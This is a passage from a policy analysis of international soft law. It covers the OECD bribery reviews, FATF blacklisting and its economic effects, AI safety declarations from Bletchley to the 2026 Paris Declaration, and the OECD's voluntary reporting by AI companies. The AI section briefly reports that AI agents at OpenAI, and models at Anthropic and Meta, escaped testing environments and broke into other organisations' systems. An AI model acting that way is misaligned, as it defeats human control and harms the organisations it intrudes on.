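The convention has always relied heavily on American prosecutors. On 5 February 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the US attorney general told them to prioritise foreign bribery that helps drug cartels and other criminal organisations, and to move away from other cases. Five days later President Trump ordered a pause in new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. He argued that the law put American companies at a disadvantage, the same problem that had led the United States to push for the convention.

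In March, the Working Group on Bribery heard an oral update from the United States on the pause (OECD, 2025). At the same meeting, Denmark apologised for submitting its reports late, and the group invited the Danish ambassador to the next plenary. The group may reasonably have wanted to see the new American policy before judging it, but Denmark's late reports were a small problem compared with the pause.

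Former officials were more outspoken. Nicola Bonucci, who had overseen the drafting of the convention as the OECD's legal director, called the pause an unwelcome signal. The International Bar Association's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* reports that he, two former chairs of the working group and others wrote to the attorney general, arguing that weaker enforcement would expose American companies to more demands for bribes because companies can refuse more easily when they can cite a strict law at home. Mondaq's *US Halt on Foreign Anti-Corruption Enforcement Prompts New European Taskforce* describes the joint taskforce that British, French and Swiss prosecutors set up on 20 March.

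The Justice Department lifted the pause in June with new guidelines. National Law Review's *Life Without Most FCPA* (2025) found that the department had so far opened no new enforcement action that year, and that the new policy explicitly favoured pursuing foreign targets. Choosing cases by their effect on American competitiveness is hard to reconcile with Article 5. Britain received a supplementary review after halting one investigation for reasons of state, so consistent treatment would mean at least a similar review of the American guidelines.

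### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

The G7 governments, the European Commission and eight other countries created the FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It now has about 40 members, and its 40 recommendations also cover terrorist financing. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to apply the same standards, although those countries had little say in writing them.

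The founders of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relied on peer review and explicitly rejected blacklists. They changed their minds in 2000, when the FATF named 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of them members. The FATF introduced its current system of lists in 2010.

The process starts with a mutual evaluation, which a country goes through about once a decade. Experts from other governments and international organisations check its laws against each recommendation and rate them from compliant to non-compliant. They also visit the country to judge how well the system works in practice. The members then discuss the draft report, adopt a final version and publish it.

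A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing and usually has about a year to show progress. If it makes too little progress, the FATF can put it on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The country agrees to an action plan and leaves the list when it has completed the plan. The grey list carries no formal restrictions on transactions. The black list is for countries with serious weaknesses that have not done enough to fix them. The FATF can ask its members to take countermeasures against these countries, as it has done with Iran and North Korea.

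### How listing changed national laws

Julia Morse, a political scientist, studied how countries responded to the lists. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she said that only about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and that more than 100 had them about six years later. None of the countries the FATF later listed had such a law in 2009, but nearly all adopted one within five years of being listed. Unlisted countries had about a 25% chance of doing so over the same length of time. Overall, Morse found that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law.

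Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes this to what she calls market enforcement. Regulators fine banks that fail to check their customers properly and expect more checks on riskier customers. Banks use a customer's country as one sign of risk, and the FATF's list provides a simple and credible measure of that risk. A payment from a listed country may therefore take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks may stop dealing with the country's banks. The country's own banks, which ordinarily resist new regulation, then lobby their government to pass the laws that the FATF wants.

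In the Philippines, the grey list had little effect at first. Lending by foreign banks fell sharply later, when the FATF threatened to move the country to a more serious category. Filipinos working abroad also found it more expensive to send money home, and the companies that handle these transfers campaigned for new laws. Morse found that countries responded fastest where cross-border banking was most important, as her explanation predicts.

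Besides market pressure, though, a listed country faces a detailed action plan, deadlines and close monitoring from the FATF. Some unlisted countries moved slowly simply because nobody was pressing them. The FATF also threatened to suspend Turkey's membership. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that listing changed laws than that banks were the reason.

### Whether banks punish listed countries

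Researchers disagree about how much financial harm the lists cause. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramaki 2016) uses records from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. After grey-listing, the number of payments a country received fell by 7% to 10%, but the number it sent did not change consistently.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026) finds larger losses. It estimates that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, mainly in emerging and developing economies. Countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after the FATF removed them from the list, perhaps because foreign banks that have left are slow to return.

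But Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that such estimates depend on which countries researchers include. Morse estimated that listing cut foreign bank lending by about 14%, but used only 10 of 47 listed countries because the economic data on the others were incomplete. Including all 47 reduces the estimated fall to about 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Banks can also consult many other lists, as well as commercial databases on individual customers, so they may not need a crude label for a whole country.

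The studies measure different things, and the payments data are the most direct evidence that banks react. Some smaller, poorer economies probably do suffer damage, but it is hard to detect in many others.

Governments may reform if they believe that FATF listing will hurt them, whether or not it does. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses used this fear to press governments to comply, and how governments used it to weaken opposition to new laws. The risk of losing access to foreign banks persuades legislators much more than criticism in an OECD survey does.

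### Objections to the lists

Critics say countries pass laws to satisfy the FATF and then fail to apply them. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) notes that 96% of states are at least largely compliant with the recommendation to criminalise money laundering. Yet leaked documents from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. In field experiments, banks often failed to screen suspicious customers, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

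The FATF rates the effectiveness of each country's system as well as its laws, and the round of evaluations that began in late 2025 gives more weight to effectiveness. This is hard to measure because nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse found that countries had fewer and less deadly attacks after adopting strong laws on terrorist financing. She cautioned, however, that governments may adopt such laws when they are already doing more against terrorism in other ways.

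The charge of unequal treatment is harder to answer. Rich members write the standards and mostly avoid the lists. Germany was slower to adopt a comprehensive law on terrorist financing than many of the countries the FATF listed. The system also gives more weight to weaknesses in a country's rules than to how much criminal money passes through it. Morse points out that if even 1% of the money passing through the United States were criminal, the total would be enormous. The FATF can reply that it has listed some of its own members, including Greece, Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. But it has never listed a G7 country, and the G7's banks and regulators give the lists much of their force.

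Rules against financial crime can also hurt poorer countries that have little of it. A small island state needs the same laws as a banking centre but has fewer officials to write and apply them. Foreign banks may decide that business there earns too little to justify the extra checks. Morse said that some Caribbean countries once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge more. For a time, no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Morse (2020), in *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, also links international financial rules to reduced trade finance from banks in weaker economies, and through that to lower exports.

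The lists are only one cause of these losses, since banks also faced stricter capital rules after the financial crisis. The FATF has told banks to judge each customer's risk rather than cut off whole countries, but it has little control over whether they comply, because banks make these decisions to protect their own profits. In 2024 it instead changed its own rules to give priority to reviewing members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors, and to generally spare the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. This is a substantial concession to its critics, though it came 14 years after the current lists began.

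### Why states chose these forms and accepted the reviews

In the negotiations over foreign bribery, the United States most wanted action but preferred a non-binding recommendation, while the more reluctant French and German governments insisted on a treaty. This contradicts the usual assumption that reluctant states prefer soft law. Germany ratified within a year, which suggests that it was not just trying to delay, but France did not ratify until July 2000.

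The soft recommendation of 1994 fits the deadlock explanation fairly well. Governments disagreed about whether to criminalise foreign bribery, and they moved to a binding rule soon after they agreed. But the competitive problem also gave them a reason to want hard law, because each needed assurance that the others would act. They kept more discretion over enforcement, leaving prosecutions to national authorities and accepting inspection by their peers without giving a court power to overrule them.

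The FATF offers better evidence for the problem-solving explanation than any of the economic reviews. The United States wanted strong international action on money laundering and chose a non-binding body to pursue it, even though governments had just agreed in a binding 1988 UN treaty to criminalize the laundering of drug money. Recommendations were also easier to update than treaties. In October 2001, less than two months after the September 11 attacks, the FATF adopted new standards on terrorist financing. By the time of the attacks, only four countries had ratified the UN's 1999 treaty on the subject.

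Self-interest is another reason for members to prefer recommendations. A treaty binds only the countries that accept it, whereas a small group can write a standard for everyone and list outsiders that fall short. Soft law here left the most powerful members with considerable discretion and reduced everyone else's. This cannot explain why the founders chose recommendations in 1989, since they did not plan to use blacklists, but it may help explain why members never turned the recommendations into a treaty.

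Countries outside the FATF joined the regional bodies and submitted to evaluations partly because refusing would not have kept them off the FATF's lists. Their consent shows that they feared the consequences of staying out, but it is little evidence of whether they thought the reviews worthwhile. FATF members had a freer choice and a better chance of passing.

Parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention also freely accepted a procedure in which they could not block criticism of themselves, because each wanted its competitors to face the same procedure. If examiners are lenient towards France, German and American exporters may lose contracts. In the OECD's economic surveys, by contrast, other members have little reason to stop a government from negotiating away a recommendation on housing or schools, because they lose almost nothing when it does.

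## International declarations on AI safety, 2023 to 2026

Governments of countries with large AI companies face much the same competitive problem that exporting countries faced over bribery, because a country that restrains its own developers may fall behind one that doesn't. So far they have responded with non-binding declarations on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. None of the six main declarations issued between November 2023 and November 2026 provides for states to examine one another's policies.

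### Four summits

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed its declaration. According to the UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), they agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that the risks were "best addressed through international cooperation".

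The Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm but made modest promises. Governments resolved to work together and to support an international network of safety research. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Each country would write its own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". The practical results were more summits and an international scientific report on AI safety, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired.

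South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the leaders' declaration, which Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* reproduces, ten countries and the European Union "call for" more cooperation, "advocate for" governance frameworks, including risk-based ones, and endorse cooperation between the public institutes that test AI models. The next day, ministers from a larger group said they would work on shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. This was the most specific safety promise at any of the summits. China attended but did not sign.

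Governments did not agree on thresholds at the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. France had broadened the agenda to jobs, energy use, competition and access for poorer countries. tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, a Lithuanian news report, counts 61 states that signed the declaration, including China, France, Germany and India. In the declaration, safety was now one of several qualities that AI should have, along with openness, inclusion, transparency and ethics.

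The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement, for almost opposite reasons. In his Paris speech, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Critics suspected that Britain simply did not want to break with the United States.

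Both countries and China were among the roughly ninety countries and international organisations that endorsed the declaration of the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration dealt mainly with economic development and wider access to AI. On safety, it mostly took note of voluntary schemes, such as a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Since the United States signed the declaration, he evidently did not consider it a form of global governance.

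| Summit | Main verbs | What governments added | What they dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | resolve, encourage | Recognition of catastrophic risk; joint research | – |
| Seoul, 2024 | call for, advocate, welcome | Cooperation between testing institutes; plans for risk thresholds | China's signature |
| Paris, 2025 | affirm | Jobs, energy, competition and access | The thresholds and the emphasis on catastrophe; the American and British signatures |
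| New Delhi, 2026 | recognise, note | Voluntary schemes to spread AI resources | Any new safety duty for developers or states |

The pattern across these declarations resembles one seen in environmental agreements, where more demanding commitments tend to attract fewer states. Both leading AI powers endorsed the New Delhi text, which did not require either to change its behavior.

### The Call for Control

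Events in the summer of 2026 brought safety back to the top of the agenda. In July, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Several heads of AI companies then called for slower development.

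On 21 September President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the United Nations. The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. In the text, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out in full, they made requests of three groups:

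- Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

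Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests an ambitious goal, but the signatories asked other states only to explore the idea. They also addressed the demand for mandatory testing to companies, which cannot impose tests on their rivals, so a government would have to legislate. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call creates no agency or testing regime and does not define the thresholds.

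International AI institutions had been proposed before the Call. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that found 47 such proposals. The Call's proposal was unusual because heads of government endorsed it.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting of political leaders and AI executives, many of whom joined by video. Nine governments and nine companies signed the resulting declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) names only six countries but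 ten companies.

The signatories of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, a declaration published by the French presidency (Élysée, 2026), are "committed to" a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They "agree to publish" the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers "commit" to disclose known risks and to have ways to shut their models down, even during training and internal use. Governments "commit" to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

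These verbs are stronger than "note" or "encourage", but qualifications weaken several of the promises. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with their existing arrangements, so a company could keep this promise without changing anything it does.

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Declaration, November |
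|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Independent evaluation where appropriate |
| Who sets standards | Governments, in coordination | National authorities, within a common framework |
| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Timely sharing; signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
| International institution | UN members should explore one | None |
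| Shutting models down | Not covered | Developers must be able to do so |
| Whistleblowers | Not covered | Confidential channels |

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration. France and Britain signed the Paris Declaration but were not among the Call's September signatories, though the Call stayed open to further endorsements. The United States and China signed neither. On 24 September, ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) listed France, Britain, the United States, China and India as absent, and suggested that some of them might prefer to launch their own initiative. France did so six weeks later. In the Paris Declaration, France and Britain acknowledged the Call as part of the groundwork for cooperation, but this does not commit them to an institution.

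Natorski finds that in earlier AI agreements, governments consulted companies and other groups but kept the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out soft commitments. This still largely applies to the Paris text, although companies signed it as parties. They agreed to comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise. Their obligations therefore depend on each authority, and may be very limited in a country that sets no standards.

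Critics, including the French AI safety group CeSIA, quickly objected that the declaration could not be enforced. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a Canadian legal scholar, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

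The lack of follow-up is the more serious problem. The OECD's bribery reviews don't impose fines either, but examiners check what each government has done. The Paris signatories appointed nobody to check whether they had kept their promises.

### What the main governments want

**The United States** opposes international control of AI and prefers to share good practice with countries it chooses. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI. A year later, President Trump wrote in a post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (quoted in Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting but did not sign.

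There is a reasonable case for the American position, but it supports American regulation instead of international regulation, and the president dismissed the need for either. Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States can already regulate them and would lose the most control to a global body. Such a body might also lock in early mistakes or give rival governments a say over American companies.

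The United States supports some declarations on AI. On 15 November it convened nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, to sign the San Francisco Declaration on the security of AI supply chains. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the signatories called this a "shared endeavour" and planned five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

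China says it supports international governance, preferably through the United Nations. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. China presents the organisation mainly as a way to share technology and help developing countries build their own capacity. Even if the organisation had a founding treaty, China could remain free to regulate its own developers as it chose, much as the OECD's binding convention leaves members free to set their own economic policy.

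Senior officials from China and the United States also met directly on 20 September 2026 and promised further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reports. An agreement between the two countries could affect frontier AI development more than any text they have both declined to sign.

European governments and middle powers have pressed hardest for verification. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. Countries with few frontier developers would also bear little of the burden of inspections and learn a lot about models built elsewhere. Governments have likewise been enthusiastic about IMF surveillance when it applies to other countries. These countries' concern can still be sincere, since an accident in a laboratory outside their authority could harm them.

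States differ in how much uniformity they want. At the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

Britain has tried to stay close to both camps. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to be an "honest broker" and to reassure President Trump that Britain would seek to balance safety and innovation, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Darren Jones, a former minister who urged him to sign the Call, said that Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models, which partly explains why the government wants to stay aligned with Washington.

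Burnham prefers to work through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. He wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers are open about risks and report incidents, independent experts can check their safeguards, and AI is used for good purposes and kept out of dangerous hands.

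The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, gives priority to access to computing power, training and the negotiations, though its members also want protection from risk. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. These countries have good reason to be wary of a small group writing standards for everyone, as the FATF did.

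Finland and Norway took account of this concern. The Call warns against a wider gap in access to AI's benefits, and its signatories included Kenya and South Africa. But they promised no money or computing power.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies in which every country could take part or be represented. Both deal only with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and other groups discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

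Governments limited what these bodies could do. The panel's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, joined only by Paraguay.

The panel released its first thematic brief on the same day as the Call. The brief dealt with AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call and the brief together and encouraged experts from AI companies and national safety institutes to engage with the panel (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

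A shared scientific assessment could help resolve disagreements that come from uncertainty. Governments that accepted the same evidence about a danger would find it harder to justify having no policy on it. But the panel studies the technology and has no mandate to judge how well a particular country regulates its developers. The dialogue also does not review individual countries in the way that the OECD and the IMF do.

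In the Paris Declaration, governments recognised the role of the international network of public testing institutes in making test results easier to compare. When two institutes test a model together, they are examining a company's product and may learn nothing about whether the government in charge would act on a bad result.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

Governments did have a binding option, a convention on AI that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 members and is separate from the European Union. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the convention on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified it, so it is not bound.

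Parties must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have ways to assess and reduce risks. They must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. This gives the conference a stronger basis for review than any of the declarations does, though how closely the parties question one another will depend on the procedures they adopt.

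The hardest question in the negotiations was whether to cover private companies. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted the obligations to apply only to public bodies unless a country chose to go further, while the European Union wanted companies included. Under the compromise, each country can apply the treaty's obligations directly to companies or deal with companies through "other appropriate measures". The treaty also exempts national security. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

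The treaty therefore binds its parties but leaves them considerable discretion over companies, which develop nearly all frontier models. It was also designed to protect human rights, so it does not require the tests for biological weapons or loss of control that the Call's supporters have in mind. Governments that disagreed about content wrote a vague rule that included a choice, instead of settling for a declaration. Schäfer describes this as one of the other ways out of a deadlock.

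The European Union went further with its AI Act, which is directly binding in its member states. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. As with the euro, governments with similar aims and a strong common institution could accept harder law than the wider world could.

### Fast technology and large harms

After the Bletchley summit in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued for starting with soft law. He said that legislation takes time and that "you need to know exactly what you're legislating for". He wanted the new safety institute to gather evidence first, but thought binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually (The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*).

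AI has changed quickly since 2023. Negotiators who had written specific tests or capability limits into a treaty that year would have been guessing about systems that did not yet exist, such as agents that can break out of a testing environment. They might have required expensive checks for minor risks and missed serious ones.

The size of the possible harm is an argument for binding rules. In the loss-avoidance model, a treaty is worthwhile despite its drawbacks when a violation would be a disaster, unless the treaty would deter almost no one. Opinions about the danger vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing the human race by the end of the decade at more than 10%, while Anews reports that Norwegian researchers disagree about the risks. But even a much smaller chance of such a catastrophe would justify a large effort to reduce it.

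These two arguments apply to different parts of an agreement, so they conflict less than they seem to. Tests and thresholds have to change with the technology, but duties to report serious incidents, admit qualified evaluators or attend an emergency meeting do not. Governments could put those duties in a treaty and let a technical body revise the tests. IMF members did something similar with the duty to consult in Article IV.

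Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years and that companies could carry on as before in the meantime. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the European Union and the United States should enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. Stricter enforcement would help, and each government could start without waiting for the others. But it would not affect developers in countries with weak laws, and existing laws mostly punish companies after something has gone wrong.

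Treaties are not always slow, because the slow part is reaching agreement on what to do. Governments negotiated the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention in about six months once most of them agreed on the substance. Soft law on AI has not been especially fast. The Manchester Compact would come four years after Bletchley, and *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham himself said waiting until November 2027 would be too slow.

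A harder objection is that a treaty might not deter the states that matter most. If the United States and China stayed out, it would mainly bind countries that do little frontier development. If they joined, someone would still have to detect violations, and much of the riskiest work happens inside companies before a model is released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this problem at the Security Council on 23 September. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also called for verification systems that keep pace with AI and let states check each other's compliance.

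A company made that last proposal, which was the closest anyone came that autumn to peer review between states on AI. The Paris signatories listed verification among their urgent priorities, but none of their specific commitments includes checks on governments.

### Motives from Bletchley to Paris

Evidence from 2023 supports the problem-solving explanation. Sunak wanted action on frontier risks, so he was not making excuses when he said at the time that he was avoiding binding rules because of uncertainty. However, he had also said he would not rush to regulate, and he was talking mainly about laws for companies. A binding text would almost certainly have lost him the American or Chinese signature. Uncertainty was therefore probably one of several reasons for choosing a soft declaration.

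This explanation has become less convincing. If governments were waiting for evidence, the incidents of 2026 should have moved them towards binding rules. Burnham now warns of a "tipping point" beyond which AI could cause significant harm. Yet Britain's testing of models before release was still voluntary in September, and his main international proposal is a compact. Not knowing exactly how to control advanced AI is a poor reason to avoid a binding duty to report when control fails.

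The American refusals are harder to explain by legal form alone. A government that merely dislikes treaties can still sign declarations, as the United States did in New Delhi and San Francisco. Yet it declined the Call and both Paris texts, none of which was binding. It may have feared that a nonbinding text would later become binding, or that other governments would cite it to criticise American policy. It may also have disagreed with the content. A binding American counter-proposal on frontier safety would have suggested a deadlock over substance, but the negotiating record so far contains none. Kratsios and Trump have objected to outside control itself, so the United States more likely refused in order to keep its discretion.

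China's motive is less clear. It has signed broad declarations and proposed a new international organisation, so it does not oppose such bodies in general. But it has not proposed letting foreign inspectors examine Chinese developers. Its proposal would also let it shape the new body's agenda from the start, which might appeal to it whatever it thinks about safety.

The Call's supporters seem to have wanted more than they asked for. Støre had an inspection agency in mind, but the signatories agreed only to explore one, presumably to attract other states and keep US participation possible. Their soft text looks like a tactical first step, so it is weak evidence that they think soft law works better. The position was also easy to take for countries with few frontier laboratories.

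Britain avoided the Call and then signed a declaration that included neither mandatory testing nor a new institution. This is consistent both with Jones's account of a government that does not want to upset the Americans and with Burnham's stated preference for the G20, so it does not establish Burnham's motive.

The negotiations over the Manchester Compact should provide better evidence, because the United States and China both belong to the G20. Britain wants independent experts to be able to check developers' safeguards. If the United States accepts the substance of those checks but insists on a voluntary text, it is protecting its discretion. If the United States and China each propose detailed rules and reject the other's, deadlock will become a more plausible explanation. If Britain could get a binding duty to report incidents but chose a voluntary one, it would need a better reason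 than the one Sunak gave in 2023.

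## Reporting on AI companies' safety promises

None of the main AI declarations lets governments review one another, but governments have asked companies to report on their own safety work. Governments agree on a code of conduct, and each company decides whether to follow it and then reports on its own compliance. The code is soft law because states negotiated it with one another. A company's pledge to follow the code is not soft law in that sense, because the company makes the pledge to its customers, the public or its own government.

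A government can pass binding rules for its own AI developers without any other country's consent. Disagreement between countries therefore cannot fully explain why a government relies on voluntary reports, though a divided legislature or a fear of falling behind foreign competitors might.

### The Hiroshima code

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, as chatbots and image generators were spreading quickly. That December their digital ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

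At Trento in March 2024, the G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring how organisations applied the code. The OECD designed a questionnaire, tried it out that summer and launched it in February 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). Its 39 questions cover seven areas: assessing risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and AI's wider benefits.

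An organisation can take part if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers cannot report. The OECD publishes the reports, but Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025) explains that a listing is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance.

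Each AI company writes its whole report itself. The OECD encourages companies to update their reports every year and analyses the reports as a group. This procedure has few of the review steps in an OECD economic survey, where the OECD drafts the report and the government under review can bargain over the draft. No outside examiners question the company, no committee holds a hearing, and nobody makes recommendations or checks later whether the company has followed them.

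### The first reports

The OECD published 19 reports in May 2025 and had 24 by late November. Bogen and colleagues read all 24, collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, users and critics. Japanese organisations wrote nine of the reports and American ones wrote seven. Canada and Germany supplied two apiece, and the other four came from South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania. None came from Britain, France or Italy, although all three belong to the G7. Eighteen of the reporting organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

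*How are AI developers managing risks?*, written for the OECD by Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), analyses the first 20 reports. *OECD Report Finds Growing Transparency Efforts Among Leading AI Developers* (Irfan, 2025) says that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part, and that the larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices. But this finding is based on the companies' own descriptions.

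The reports were between 9 and 60 pages long and hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described their practices as a whole, ten combined company-wide policies with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as AI developers and six mainly as AI users. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find model tests in one report and general policy in the other.

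The questions made this worse because many asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can later change. Some of the most closely watched model developers gave less detail than they could have and pointed readers to their own published policies.

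Participants still thought the exercise was useful. In *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early summary of the results, the OECD reports that taking part helped them coordinate internally, compare themselves with others and clarify who was responsible for what. Bogen and colleagues add that companies could improve their reputation with customers and recruits, and influence later rules. Irfan quotes a Microsoft director who hoped that the framework would streamline reporting. But a company can get most of these benefits without changing how it builds or releases a model.

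Companies were less keen on being compared. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participants, and their proposal to score or rank the reports met objections. A company that expects a low score can stay out of a voluntary scheme. But if the reports can't be compared, a careful company gains little over a careless one that writes a good report. Exporting countries solved a similar problem in the bribery reviews by requiring every party to the convention to undergo the same examination.

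### The 2026 version

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which addresses some of these complaints. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, and developers and users of AI can each focus on the questions that apply to them. The OECD also simplified the questionnaire to attract smaller organisations and added questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

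More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as organisations that are not AI companies, such as a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which had both reported in 2025, were not on the list, and nor were Meta, Nvidia or Elon Musk's xAI. Companies could report without pledging, so their absence is only weak evidence that they had lost interest. The G7's leaders did not mention the framework in the texts from their June summit at Évian.

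The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gave 1 September as the deadline for reports to be included in its next analysis. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 31 reports submitted between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025. At least twenty or so organisations that had pledged to report had still not done so. The OECD will now include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

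In the new answers, Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Of these, 20 reported specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. This is useful to know because an agent's access largely determines how much damage it can do.

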